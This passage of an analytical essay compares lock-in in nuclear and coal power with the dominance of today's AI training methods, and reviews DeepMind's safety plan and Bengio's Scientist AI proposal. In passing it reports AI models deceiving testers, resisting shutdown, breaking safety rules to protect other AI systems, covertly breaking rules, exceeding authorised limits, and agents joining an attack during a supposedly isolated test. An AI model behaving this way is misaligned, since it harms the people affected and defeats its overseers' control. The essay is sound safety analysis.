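All this concerns differences between reactors, and those are small beside the difference between nuclear power and coal. Hannah Ritchie's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?*, published by Our World in Data, gives widely used estimates of deaths per terawatt-hour, roughly the electricity that 150,000 Europeans use in a year:

| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
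|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Gas | 2.8 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

The coal figure comes from a 2007 study of European power plants by Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson in *The Lancet*, and almost all of those deaths are from air pollution. The nuclear figure counts 433 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,314 from the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, where the evacuation caused most of the deaths. Estimates for Chernobyl vary widely. One of the highest, 60,000 eventual cancer deaths, would raise the nuclear rate to about 0.6, still about forty times lower than coal's. These rates leave out the risk that nuclear technology spreads weapons, and a future accident could be worse than any so far. Even so, replacing coal with an ordinary light-water reactor achieved nearly all of the possible safety improvement.

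American reactor orders dried up before Three Mile Island. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* (1984), written for Congress, found that every plant then operating or under active construction had been ordered in 1974 or earlier. In *The second nuclear ERA*, Spiewak, Phung and colleagues (1985) blamed the decline on slow growth in demand, high costs and public opposition.

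The transition first stalled because demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had planned for. In 1974 they expected peak demand to grow by 7.6 per cent a year, according to the National Research Council's *Nuclear Power* (1992). At that rate they would need twice as much capacity within a decade. Actual growth was 2.9 per cent, which required about a third more. Utilities had ordered far too many plants, and nuclear plants were the worst kind to over-order because they cost so much up front and could take nearly 15 years to build.

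Construction costs were rising too. Weinberg and colleagues put the average cost of reactors finished before 1981 at $587 per kilowatt in 1983 dollars, and the cost of those due later in the decade at anywhere from $1,100 to more than $3,500. Other pressures outweighed any savings from experience in building light-water plants. Falling construction costs therefore cannot explain why light water stayed ahead of its rivals after the mid-1970s. Trained staff, established fuel suppliers and familiar rules are more likely explanations. John Lindberg notes in Nuclear Engineering International that regulation developed alongside light water, so a company with a different reactor has to fit it into rules written for light-water designs.

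According to the National Research Council, nuclear electricity from major private utilities cost an average of 5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour by 1988, compared with 3.1 cents for coal. Most of the gap was the capital cost of the plants. The price of coal power did not include the deaths it caused. The gap equals $25 million per terawatt-hour, so at Ritchie's death rates, nuclear cost society less than coal if avoiding a death was worth more than about $1 million. American regulators commonly use a value several times higher, even after adjusting for inflation. This estimate is rough because it applies European death rates to American plants, but it suggests that a charge on pollution would have made nuclear the cheaper choice for many utilities.

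It is harder to settle how much of the cost regulators caused. Protecting a plant against earthquakes added about $150 million on average, and Weinberg and colleagues doubted whether the extra bracing made it safer. Utility staff complained that adding more and more safety systems could make a plant harder to run. But the Office of Technology Assessment points out that the accidents at Three Mile Island and at Browns Ferry in Alabama followed sequences that nobody had properly understood in advance, so some expensive changes were unavoidable. It also found that Duke Power had finished one reactor at its McGuire station in North Carolina for $900 per kilowatt, less than a third of the cost of the Shoreham plant in New York, even though the same federal agency regulated both. Weinberg and colleagues attributed most of the increase in costs to poor labour productivity, high interest rates and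 drawn-out schedules, though safety rules contributed to some of those delays.

More recent projects have had the same problem. Two new light-water reactors at Vogtle in Georgia entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original cost. A similar pair in South Carolina was abandoned half-built.

The clearest evidence that public opposition mattered comes from finished plants, where construction cost was no longer a reason to stop. In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5 per cent to 49.5 against starting up a completed reactor at Zwentendorf, and it never ran. The Shoreham plant was also complete when New York State and the plant's owner agreed to close it in 1989, after local officials refused to take part in evacuation planning. Germany shut its last three working reactors in April 2023, when coal still supplied about a quarter of its electricity. Opposition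 also made new plants riskier for investors, so part of its effect is counted as cost.

Lindberg argues that a loss of confidence in light-water reactors is more likely to end a country's nuclear programme than to prompt a search for another design. The Austrian and German decisions fit that view. But France built dozens of light-water reactors after 1974 through a state-owned utility and now gets about two-thirds of its electricity from them, so the design did not doom the industry everywhere.

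Coal, oil and gas companies stood to gain if nuclear power failed, and some acted on that interest. From 2017 the American Petroleum Institute, which represents oil and gas firms, campaigned in Pennsylvania against state payments to keep old reactors open. But American reactor orders had collapsed some forty years earlier, and there is much less evidence that fossil-fuel companies caused that collapse. The Office of Technology Assessment listed seven parties whose conflicting demands had produced the deadlock: utilities, safety regulators, critics of nuclear power, the public, reactor suppliers, investors and the state commissions that set electricity prices. The coal industry was not on the list. Utilities were the incumbents in electricity, and many owned coal plants, yet they rushed to buy reactors in the 1960s. They stopped when electricity demand slowed and reactors became a financial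 risk. Much of the organized resistance came from citizens who feared an accident.

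## The early lead of today's AI methods and the safer designs proposed

Companies that build the most capable AI systems have settled on one general method, much as reactor builders settled on light water. They train a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, to predict the next word in vast amounts of text. They then use reinforcement learning, which makes answers or actions that score well more likely. Increasingly, they turn the trained network into an agent, which pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, attributes most of AI's progress to growth in computing power, data and the efficiency of algorithms. It cites an estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between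 2010 and 2024.

Some researchers think this method tends to produce systems with goals that nobody chose, and they have proposed designs meant to avoid the problem. None of these designs has nearly as much money or staff behind it. That could be because the established method got ahead early, or because it works better.

### Chips, skills and tests

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) named one way an early lead can grow in AI. An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Her main example of an idea that lost at first is the neural network. Researchers had most of the methods for training deep networks by the end of the 1980s, but few took the approach seriously until about 2010. Ordinary processors handle instructions largely in sequence, while a neural network needs huge numbers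 of simple multiplications at once. Graphics processors (GPUs), which chip makers had developed for video games, happened to be good at this. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that could recognize cats. A year later, another team did the same with two cores and four GPUs.

Neural networks also had an established rival in symbolic AI, which relies on rules and facts that people write down. Most AI researchers worked on symbolic AI from the 1960s to the mid-1980s. Students learned LISP or Prolog, programming languages that suited logical rules but made neural networks awkward to build. Hooker's history shows that a lead in tools can delay a good idea for decades, but also that the lead can end, as it did here when another industry accidentally produced a chip that suited neural networks.

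Chip makers now design chips specifically for neural networks. Hooker reported in 2020 that a new chip typically cost $30–80 million and took two or three years to develop, and that it made commercial sense only if demand lasted more than three years. Designers therefore favour methods that already have paying users. The capsule network, a 2017 design meant to recognize objects from unfamiliar angles, suffered because it ran very slowly on GPUs and on Google's own AI chips, though it ran reasonably well on ordinary processors. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that the same could happen to text diffusion, which refines a whole passage at once, whereas today's leading models add one word at a time. However, today's chips have not shut that method out, since Google demonstrated an experimental text-diffusion model in May 2025.

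Hardware may be only part of the reason that alternative designs are neglected. *Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) describes two ideas from biology that most AI researchers ignore. One is the spiking network, whose artificial neurons respond only when their inputs change. It would save energy but is hard to run on standard chips. The other changes how each artificial neuron combines its inputs, and would often take a single line of code. Few researchers have adopted that one either, which Fishman and Hancox-Li attribute to the field caring about what works and having little interest in copying the brain.

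More people also study and work on the established method. Shah and colleagues note that AI courses on the teaching website Coursera attracted 6.8 million enrolments in 2023. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) tracked about 919,000 moves by researchers between areas of computer science and found that 54 per cent ended in AI. Investors' expectations also reinforce the established method. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, had grown about thirtyfold in the five years before Shah and colleagues wrote, and that growth depends on customers continuing to train large networks.

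Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing systems, may favour the established method too. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports an argument by Koch and Peterson that several older approaches faded from AI research after about 2014 partly because the field judges methods by their benchmark scores. Deep learning reliably scores higher with more data and computation, so a researcher who needs a record score to publish is safest making small improvements to it. But benchmarks also measure things that users want, such as accurate translation, and deep learning did become better at them. Boosting, one of the older approaches, is still widely used in industry for data in tables, where it works well.

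### Is AI research narrowing?

If the lead is compounding, research should be crowding into fewer topics. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, looked for this in a large public archive of papers. On two of their three measures, the variety of AI research grew after 2012 but stopped growing from 2017. On the third, which ignores how many papers each topic attracts, variety generally levelled off earlier. Research involving companies was less varied than the rest on all three measures. The main finding was that variety had stopped growing, although the title refers to a narrowing and some of their checks did show a decline.

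More recent figures do show a fall, but they cover computer science as a whole. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the wording of randomly paired papers overlapped. Between 2015 and 2025, papers in computer science became steadily more alike, while those in mathematics and physics hardly changed. The trend began well before chatbots became popular and has slowed slightly since 2021.

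Growth in AI's share of computer science papers would by itself make the field look more uniform, even if research within AI had not narrowed. According to *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, that share rose from 40 per cent in 2017 to over 55 per cent in 2025. The chance that two randomly chosen papers are both about AI therefore rose from 16 per cent to about 30 per cent.

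*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) comes closer to answering the question because it covers only AI conferences. By 2025, large language models, the networks behind chatbots, had overtaken the long-standing leading topics at the three main machine-learning conferences. AI research has become more concentrated as older subjects have lost share, but researchers still published many papers on them at NeurIPS, the largest of the three. This concentration would look much the same whether researchers chose language models because they had a head start or because they were a better method.

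### DeepMind's case that the method will last

Shah and colleagues expect today's AI methods to remain dominant for the foreseeable future, and they designed DeepMind's safety plan around that assumption. They argue that these methods have a first-mover advantage in capital and skills. Companies have bought chips and built data centres for them, and a different approach could not use that hardware as efficiently. Engineers have trained in the same methods and will mostly go on improving them.

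They add that as long as the current paradigm keeps producing results, companies have less reason to pay for alternatives, which are riskier, take longer to pay off and could make the equipment they have already bought obsolete. They also say they know of no mature or even nascent alternative that comes close to competing.

Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that rising costs could count against their view. The cost of training the leading systems grew by a factor of 2.4 a year between 2016 and 2024, according to an estimate they cite, or about 1,100-fold over the eight years. If that continues, developers will have a growing incentive to find a cheaper method. Shah and colleagues still expect the current paradigm to attract the vast majority of research money.

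DeepMind makes a convincing case for a first-mover advantage, but its owner, Google, has invested heavily in the paradigm DeepMind expects to last. The counterargument offers less hope for safety than it may seem to, because a cheaper method would not necessarily be safer and could even put dangerous capabilities within reach of more people.

They also define the paradigm very broadly, to include almost any system that uses large amounts of computation and data to learn or search. Their examples of a real break from it are systems that hardly learn from data at all and computer emulations of human brains. A safer design that still trained a large neural network would count as a continuation, so their argument is little help in judging whether such a design could catch on.

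### Scientist AI

The best-developed proposal for a safer substitute, Scientist AI, is of this kind. Its main advocate is Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, who founded the Montréal nonprofit LawZero to develop it. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) object to both stages of today's training. A network that learns to imitate human writing may also learn to imitate human drives, such as self-preservation. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for the effect its answers have on the people judging them. Bengio and colleagues think the combination produces "implicit agency", goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified. They point to tests in which current models deceived people or resisted shutdown. *AI Safety* (2026) adds cases in which models broke safety rules to protect other AI systems.

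The core of Scientist AI is a Predictor, a neural network that takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Two features of its training are meant to ensure that it has no goals.

The first is a strict separation between "someone said X" and "X is true". Suppose ten websites recommend a drug for migraine. An ordinary language model learns to write similar recommendations. For Scientist AI, software first records that each site, on a given date, claimed the drug relieves migraine. It records only measurements, proofs and the results of computations as facts. The Predictor then judges whether the drug relieves migraine by how well that hypothesis explains the claims and the other evidence, compared with rival explanations such as "the manufacturer paid for these pages". A second component, the Explainer, proposes these explanations in plain language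 so people can inspect them. A user can then ask whether the drug works, rather than what people usually write about it. In the same way, a story in which a robot begs not to be switched off becomes evidence about what authors write, and the Predictor is not rewarded for copying the robot.

The second feature is that training never rewards the consequences of an answer. A published forecast that a bank will fail can cause the bank to fail, so a model rewarded whenever its published forecasts came true could learn to start bank runs. The Predictor instead trains on a fixed set of data. What happens after its release can enter the data for a later version, but only as ordinary records. Developers also must not choose between versions based on how well they performed after release. That rule would be awkward for software companies, which routinely try out several versions and keep the one customers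 like best.

Separate code, which people can audit, handles anything that requires action. Before releasing an answer, it queries the Predictor for how much the answer would raise the odds of a specified harm compared with giving no answer. If the increase reaches a set limit, the code withholds the answer.

### The safety argument of July 2026

Bengio and colleagues argue mathematically that this kind of training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it, even with the safety check in place, would raise the odds of the specified harm above an acceptable level.

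Training starts from a network with random settings. Imagine all the networks that could result from random settings, sorted into groups that make about the same amount of error on the training data. Let R be the largest share of dangerous networks in any group, and let C be the most by which training can multiply that share. The theorem is then

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

If one network in a billion is dangerous and training can multiply that by at most a thousand, the probability of getting a dangerous network is at most one in a million. If training can multiply it by a billion, the limit is 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing.

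The proof takes only a few lines, so the dispute is about whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm needs many errors that fit together. Their example is a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To do severe harm to 100 users, it might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each, or 10,000 in all. If the errors were independent and each had a 1 per cent chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 1 in 10 to the power of 20,000.

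Bengio and colleagues say that this number is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence. But the example shows where the argument could fail, because a neural network's errors often have a common cause. If a single blind spot, such as not recognizing that flattery can reinforce a delusion, produced all 10,000 errors, the chance would be 1 in 100. They reply that training contains no signal that favours such coordinated errors, so they expect C to be small as well. That is plausible for deliberate deception, but less reassuring for a blind spot that the training data encourages.

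Neither number can be calculated in practice. Testers could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar training error, but failing to find them would not prove that R is small. The argument also requires that nobody chose the data to steer the system towards harm, and that even a perfect Predictor, which draws the best conclusions from the data, is safe when used with the check. Training must also ignore consequences, and they acknowledge that this is hard to verify from the system's behaviour.

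The theorem covers only hidden goals in the Predictor itself. It leaves out deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, groups of Predictors that interact, and agents built on top of a Predictor. LawZero (2026) lists most of these limits in its announcement but also claims that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". The paper supports this only as data and computing power grow without limit. It doesn't show that a Predictor of practical size would be as accurate as an ordinary model that cost the same to train. It also doesn't include a working method for turning ordinary text into "someone said X" records. It lists the requirements for one and leaves the experiments for later.

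### Other designs with guarantees

A related proposal is to build AI systems that come with mathematical proofs of safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Bengio, describes three parts this would need: a mathematical model of the world, a precise statement of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the AI's behaviour stays within those limits.

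Safety proofs seem most promising for well-understood tasks such as balancing an electricity grid, where engineers already have good models. They are much harder to produce for an AI that talks to people, because nobody has an accurate mathematical model of how people respond to conversation, and a proof based on a wrong model gives little protection. Shah and colleagues accept that some approaches could offer stronger guarantees than theirs, but doubt that they will be ready in time.

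### Would it do the same job?

Customers increasingly pay for agents that write software or carry out research, and a system that only estimates probabilities cannot do either by itself. A developer could turn it into an agent by adding code that repeatedly queries it for the action most likely to achieve a goal. LawZero is working on agents, but its July argument does not apply to them. The safety case for Scientist AI is therefore less complete the closer the system comes to doing this work. This objection is more serious than the lack of a large demonstration, which more funding could fix.

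LawZero also wants to use the Predictor as a guardrail that blocks harmful actions by other companies' AI systems. *AI Safety* gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor estimates what would happen if it did, and independent checks and other controls surround both systems. Developers could adopt a guardrail more easily than they could replace their agents, because they could keep selling them. But they would still train those agents in the way that Bengio and colleagues consider dangerous.

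### What the funding gap means

LawZero launched in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors, according to press reports. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that training GPT-4, released in 2023, cost more than $100 million. If costs kept growing 2.4-fold a year, the rate Shah and colleagues cite, training a leading model in 2026 would cost well over $1 billion. The largest technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, more than ten thousand times LawZero's initial funding.

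These comparisons exaggerate the disadvantage. Most data-centre spending pays for services to customers, not for research into new methods. Bengio and colleagues also thank the Gates Foundation and the British research agency ARIA for support, so LawZero has probably raised more since its launch. It doesn't need a frontier-sized system to test the idea on a small scale.

Scientist AI can also reuse much of what the incumbents have paid for. Its Predictor is a neural network trained by step-by-step adjustment, much as today's models are, so the same chips, software and engineers should be useful for it, though generating and checking explanations will add to the cost. Capsule networks suffered because their basic operations didn't suit the chips. PIUS, a Swedish reactor design, also shared technology with its competitors, since it used ordinary water as they did, but its developers never found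 anyone to pay for a prototype.

### Can today's methods be made safe?

Many researchers at the leading developers think a replacement is unnecessary because they can make current systems safe enough. DeepMind's plan has two lines of defence. The first is to train the model well, using other AI systems to help people judge its work and searching for situations in which it misbehaves. The second, in case training fails, is to limit what the model can access and monitor what it does, as if it were an employee who might be a spy.

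Shah and colleagues prefer measures that fit existing systems because they think very powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030. They also expect capabilities to improve without huge jumps, which would let developers test their defences on each generation before building the next. This is a strong argument against waiting for Scientist AI, but not against developing it at the same time.

Some evidence suggests that training can reduce bad behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) taught OpenAI models to reason about written rules against deception. In their tests, the rate of covert rule-breaking by one model, o3, fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. The models also became more likely to detect that they were being tested, which may explain part of the improvement.

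*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorized to do. Training had failed to prevent the problem, but testing caught it before public release. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 on an earlier incident in which about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a test that was supposed to be isolated. In that case, testing failed as a safeguard too. These incidents strengthen the case for trying other designs, but they are not evidence that any particular alternative would have done better.

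### A lead or a lock-in?

A harmful lock-in would require a better alternative to today's AI methods and a head start that keeps developers from adopting it, and there is no proof of either yet. Nobody has built Scientist AI at a large enough scale to compare its usefulness or safety with a leading model's.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company founded in 2023, had no long history of investment in AI products to protect, yet it also chose to train large language models. This suggests that incumbents' old investments are not the whole reason companies use this method. An early lead could still help explain DeepSeek's choice, since a new company can use the software, chips and trained staff that have built up around the established method. The choice would also make sense if the method were simply the best one available.

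For now, the evidence supports a large lead for today's AI methods, but not a lock-in to a worse technology. This resembles the bandit model more than Arthur's, because nobody has tried Scientist AI enough to know how good it is. Every developer would benefit from knowing whether it works, but each would rather someone else paid to find out.

LawZero or a university could run a fairly cheap first test by training a medium-sized Predictor and an ordinary model on the same budget, then comparing how well they forecast events and how many harmful actions by AI agents each one catches. If the Predictor did clearly worse, the claim that the field has locked out a better design would be much weaker. If it did as well or better, and developers still refused to build larger versions, lock-in would become a much more likely explanation.

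## Capital already spent: power plants and data centres

A coal plant can keep running for decades after cleaner plants become cheaper to build, because its owner has already paid for it and compares only its running cost with the full cost of a replacement. AI companies have also spent hundreds of billions of dollars on equipment, but most of their chips will wear out or become outdated much sooner than a power plant, and many could run a different kind of AI.

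### Why an old plant outlasts a cheaper rival

Suppose electricity costs the following amounts per megawatt-hour (MWh), about what one European uses in two months. The figures are illustrative.

| | Cost per MWh |
|---|---|
| Running an existing coal plant | $35 |
| Building and running a new coal plant | $80 |
| Building and running a new clean plant | $45 |

A company that needs a new plant saves $35 per MWh by choosing the clean one, but a company that already owns a coal plant would lose $10 per MWh by replacing it. Companies therefore choose clean power for every new plant but keep their existing coal plants until clean power's full cost falls below $35 per MWh or the government charges enough for pollution. If the coal plant emits one tonne of carbon dioxide (CO2) per MWh, any charge above $10 a tonne would make replacing it cheaper than keeping it.

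The coal plant can be a bad investment and still stay open. If clean power holds the price of electricity at $45, the plant earns $10 above its running cost. It needed a margin of about $45 to pay for its construction, but its owner would lose even more by closing it. If the owner goes bankrupt, whoever buys the plant has the same reason to run it.

The owner is right to ignore the construction cost, so this differs from the sunk cost fallacy, in which people continue with something because they have already spent money on it. Society also saves money by running the old plant if its pollution does less than $10 of harm per MWh. But on Hannah Ritchie's figures, air pollution from coal does about $25 of harm per MWh, even if avoiding a death is worth only $1 million. Closing the plant would then be worthwhile for society, although its owner would lose money.

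*Carbon Lock-In* (Seto, Davis and colleagues, 2016) reports estimates that replacing a coal plant early could take a carbon price of up to $100 a tonne, and replacing a petrol car more than $1,000 a tonne. Those estimates date from 2015, and clean power and electric cars have become cheaper since.

Uncertainty about carbon prices gives owners another reason to delay closing plants. In *Optimal Retirement of European Fossil Fuel Power Plants*, Rhoden (2026) modelled 850 plants whose owners decide every five years whether to keep running or close for good. With a known carbon price, a typical hard-coal plant closes at about €42 a tonne. If the price might rise or fall by half, with the same average, the owner waits until about €47, because the price might drop and a closed plant can't reopen.

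In the same model, a rising carbon price closes gas plants first, at about €45, and lignite plants last, at about €68. Lignite, a soft brown coal, emits roughly three times as much CO2 per MWh as gas, but it is so cheap to mine that lignite plants can stay open at a higher carbon price. A carbon price can therefore close the less harmful plants first if they cost more to run.

The exact prices are less reliable. Every plant in the model closes immediately at a carbon price of around €80, but Europe's price was about that in 2025 and most of the real plants are still open. Rhoden left out the payments that plants receive for being available and the rise in electricity prices that mass closures would cause. The closure price also depends on whether a plant can shut temporarily. An earlier study of one European coal station found that having this option raised the carbon price at which it would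 close permanently from €46 to above €162.

High running costs alone don't always close a power plant. Energy Innovation, a research group, estimated in 2023 that 209 of 210 American coal plants cost more to run than it would cost to build and run new wind or solar, after subsidies. Many of them have stayed open, partly because coal plants can run on windless nights and partly because many American utilities can pass their coal costs on to customers who have no other supplier.

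### How quickly the stock turns over

If plants last 40 years and there are equal numbers of every age, 2.5 per cent of them retire each year. Even if every replacement is clean, half the old plants are still running after 20 years. By the time the last old plant closes, together they will have emitted as much as if all of them had run for 20 years.

The ages of real power plants are less evenly spread. Many American coal plants are more than 40 years old, while China built most of its plants after 2005. If China's plants last 40 years, most would still be running in 2045.

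Money already spent cannot explain why companies are still building coal plants. *Forecasting coal power plant retirement ages and lock-in with random forest regression* counts about 2,000 gigawatts of coal plants worldwide and another 450 gigawatts of new construction. In 2024 China began building about 95 gigawatts of coal power while also installing record amounts of solar. After the power shortages of 2021, its officials wanted plants that could run on demand. That reason for choosing coal would apply even if China had no old plants.

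### Carbon lock-in

Unruh (2000), in *Understanding carbon lock-in*, asked why technologies that seemed to save both money and carbon were spreading slowly. He argued that industrial economies were locked into fossil fuels by a "techno-institutional complex", in which technologies and the organisations around them develop together and reinforce each other. For example, as more people bought cars, governments built more roads and businesses opened more petrol stations, which made cars more useful. He called this carbon lock-in and described it as persistent but not permanent.

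Seto and colleagues divide it into three parts:

- **Infrastructure and technology** include power plants, and also pipelines and refineries that would be worth little without fossil fuels. Their owners have a reason to defend the fuel even if they burn none of it themselves.
- **Institutions** include laws, subsidies and government agencies. Powerful groups often design these to last, so this kind of lock-in is more deliberate than an early lead in a market.
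- **Behaviour** includes habits and expectations about travel, heating and comfort. Someone who lives in a suburb without buses will probably drive, whatever happens to the price of coal.

Because carbon lock-in has three parts, replacing one machine may not be enough. An electric car still needs somewhere to charge, and a city built around driving will use a lot of energy even after its cars become electric. But the concept is so broad that almost any delay could count as lock-in. It is easier to test if someone identifies the particular cost that stops a switch, as in the coal example, and checks whether removing it makes a difference.

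Clean technologies can also hold one another back. Seto and colleagues point out that American agencies spent far less on perovskite, a promising solar cell material, than on the silicon cells that already dominated the market.

### Emissions already committed

Researchers estimate how much CO2 existing equipment would emit if people ran it as usual until the end of its expected life. They multiply each plant's annual emissions by its remaining years and add up the results. The total is called committed emissions, though owners don't have to run their plants that long.

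The estimated future CO2 emissions from existing power plants depend heavily on how long the plants are assumed to run. Seto and colleagues cite a worldwide estimate of 307 billion tonnes if plants last 40 years, 98 billion if they last 20 and 578 billion if they last 60. Halving the lifetime from 40 years to 20 cuts the total by more than half because plants already over 20 years old retire at once and the rest run for 20 fewer years.

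A later study, *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5C target* (Tong, 2019), covered factories, vehicles and buildings as well as power plants. It estimated the committed emissions of everything in use in 2018 at about 658 billion tonnes, with a range from 226 to 1,479 billion. Proposed but unfinished power plants would add 188 billion.

The world can now emit only about 150 billion tonnes of CO2 before warming reaches 1.5°C, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). Fossil fuels emitted roughly 300 billion tonnes between 2018 and 2025. Even if all of that came from equipment in the 2018 count, more than 350 billion tonnes of that equipment's committed emissions would remain, over twice the remaining budget. This central estimate excludes everything built since. CSIRO's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2025), from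 Australia's national science agency, gave larger budgets of 525 billion tonnes for 1.7°C and 1,055 billion for 2°C. Existing equipment therefore makes the 1.5°C limit, but not the 2°C limit, very hard to meet without early closures.

Plants can also emit much less without closing if they run only when needed, such as on cold evenings, instead of day and night. In Rhoden's data, Europe's hard-coal plants produce on average only 19 per cent of what they could at full power all year.

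### Who loses when assets are stranded

Closing a plant early can cause two kinds of loss, which Seto and colleagues call stranded investment and stranded profit. The owner of a ten-year-old plant may not yet have recovered its construction cost, while the owner of a 45-year-old plant probably has and so loses only the profit from running it longer. A government might reasonably compensate the first owner more than the second.

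Fuel in the ground can be stranded too. *Use of evidence and expertise in UK climate governance* cites an estimate that the oil, gas and coal in fields and mines already approved and financed would release 936 billion tonnes of CO2. Much of this fuel is for the plants and cars in the other counts, so adding the totals would count some emissions twice.

In 2022 the economist Gregor Semieniuk and colleagues estimated that plausible climate policies could eliminate more than $1 trillion in expected oil and gas profits. They traced the ownership of about 43,000 oil and gas assets through a network of 1.8 million companies. Most of the market risk fell on private investors in rich countries, including members of pension funds. The size of the estimated loss depends on how much profit investors expected before the policy changed.

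Owners don't always bear the loss when a plant closes early. Germany agreed to pay the power companies RWE and LEAG up to €4.35 billion for giving up lignite, which moved part of the cost to taxpayers. American regulators often let a utility go on charging customers for a plant after it closes. Such payments can speed up closure, but they also give investors reason to think that the next risky plant may be safer to finance than it looks.

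### Have new energy sources replaced old ones?

In *More and More and More* (2024), the French historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz argues that new energy sources have mostly added to old ones, rather than replacing them in a series of transitions from wood to coal to oil. The world burns roughly ten times as much coal as it did in 1900. New sources also increased demand for older materials. British coal mines in the early 1900s used more timber to hold up their roofs than Britain had burned as fuel in the 1750s, and the cars that run on oil are made of steel, which usually takes coal to produce. Fressoz concludes that there is no historical precedent for giving up fossil fuels, and that calling this a "transition" makes the job sound more familiar than it is.

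World totals can hide real replacement, however. Coal supplied about 40 per cent of Britain's electricity in 2012 and none after the last coal plant closed in September 2024. Fressoz could answer that Britain replaced some of that coal with gas and wood, and still imports goods made with coal. But in the past, new fuels often had new uses, such as oil in aircraft, whereas solar and coal plants sell the same electricity. Few past governments tried to phase out the older fuel, either.

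Both sides can be partly right because demand for electricity is growing. Suppose demand rises by 3 per cent a year while 2.5 per cent of plants retire. The industry needs new plants equal to 5.5 per cent of current supply. If builders can complete clean plants equal to only 3 per cent, those plants meet the new demand but don't replace any existing supply. Utilities have to supply the other 2.5 per cent by building new fossil plants or keeping old ones open. Clean plants start to replace fossil plants once clean supply grows faster than demand.

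Electricity may now be close to that point. Deng, Zhu and colleagues found in *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025* (2026) that power plant emissions fell by 0.9 per cent in 2025, even though total fossil and industrial emissions rose by 0.7 per cent. The Global Carbon Project estimates that solar, wind and electric vehicles met two thirds of the growth in total energy demand in 2026. It projects a 0.4 per cent fall in fossil emissions, but a 0.6 per cent rise in coal emissions.

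In We Demain's *Émissions de CO₂* (2026), the project's leader, Pierre Friedlingstein, attributes about half of the overall fall to the war in Iran and the resulting oil shock. The article also reports a projection that clean technologies will offset only 64 to 79 per cent of the emissions growth from rising demand by 2028. Fressoz is therefore still right about the world's coal, but his history is a weak guide to what happens once clean power grows faster than demand.

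### What AI companies have already paid for

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, 77 per cent more than the year before, according to a count published by Tom's Hardware after their first-quarter results. The money goes on assets with very different lives:

| Asset | Typical life | Could a safer neural network use it? | Could a very different kind of AI use it? |
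|---|---|---|---|
| Leading trained model | Often about a year before a successor replaces it | Perhaps as a starting point | Probably not |
| AI chips | Five or six years in company accounts | Yes | Often poorly |
| Buildings | Decades | Yes | Yes |
| Power plants and grid connections | Decades | Yes | Yes |

The longest-lasting assets are the least tied to today's AI methods. A power line can supply any computer, and a building can hold different chips if its cooling suits them. DeepMind's point that a new approach could make existing equipment obsolete therefore applies mainly to chips. It hardly applies to a design like Scientist AI, which also involves training a neural network.

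If chips last five years and there are equal numbers of every age, 20 per cent retire each year, eight times the rate for power plants that last 40 years. But AI companies bought most of their chips recently. If purchases grew by 77 per cent every year, chips in their last year would make up less than 5 per cent of the stock by cost, and the following year's purchases would equal about 80 per cent of the entire stock. Companies that wanted different chips could therefore make them most of their stock within a couple of years, through new orders alone.

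Five years is an accounting estimate, and companies disagree about it. In 2025 Amazon cut its estimate for some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI, while Meta raised its own to five and a half. A chip may run for longer because, like an old coal plant, it is worth running as long as it earns more than it costs to operate. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, draws up to 700 watts. Even if cooling and the rest of the server double that, electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about 11 cents an hour. Companies were renting these chips for around $2 an hour in 2025, so the rent could fall a long way before it made sense to switch them off. Unlike a coal plant, though, an old chip can be switched to running a safer model.

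Debt and long-term contracts could constrain AI companies more tightly. In 2025 Meta and outside investors arranged about $27 billion of financing for a data centre in Louisiana. Microsoft has agreed to buy power for 20 years from a reactor that Constellation plans to restart at Three Mile Island. Lenders and power companies must be paid whichever kind of AI a company sells. A company with large fixed payments would therefore find it hard to adopt a safer system that earned less, even if that system ran well on the company's existing chips. If Scientist AI could not do the work that customers now buy from agents, lost revenue would be a bigger obstacle than wasted equipment.

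The short lives of AI chips also make waiting expensive. A company with $100 billion of new chips that last five years loses about $10 billion of their value in six months. If it left them idle during a safety pause, it would get little in return for that loss. Pausing only training would cost less, because the chips could still serve customers.

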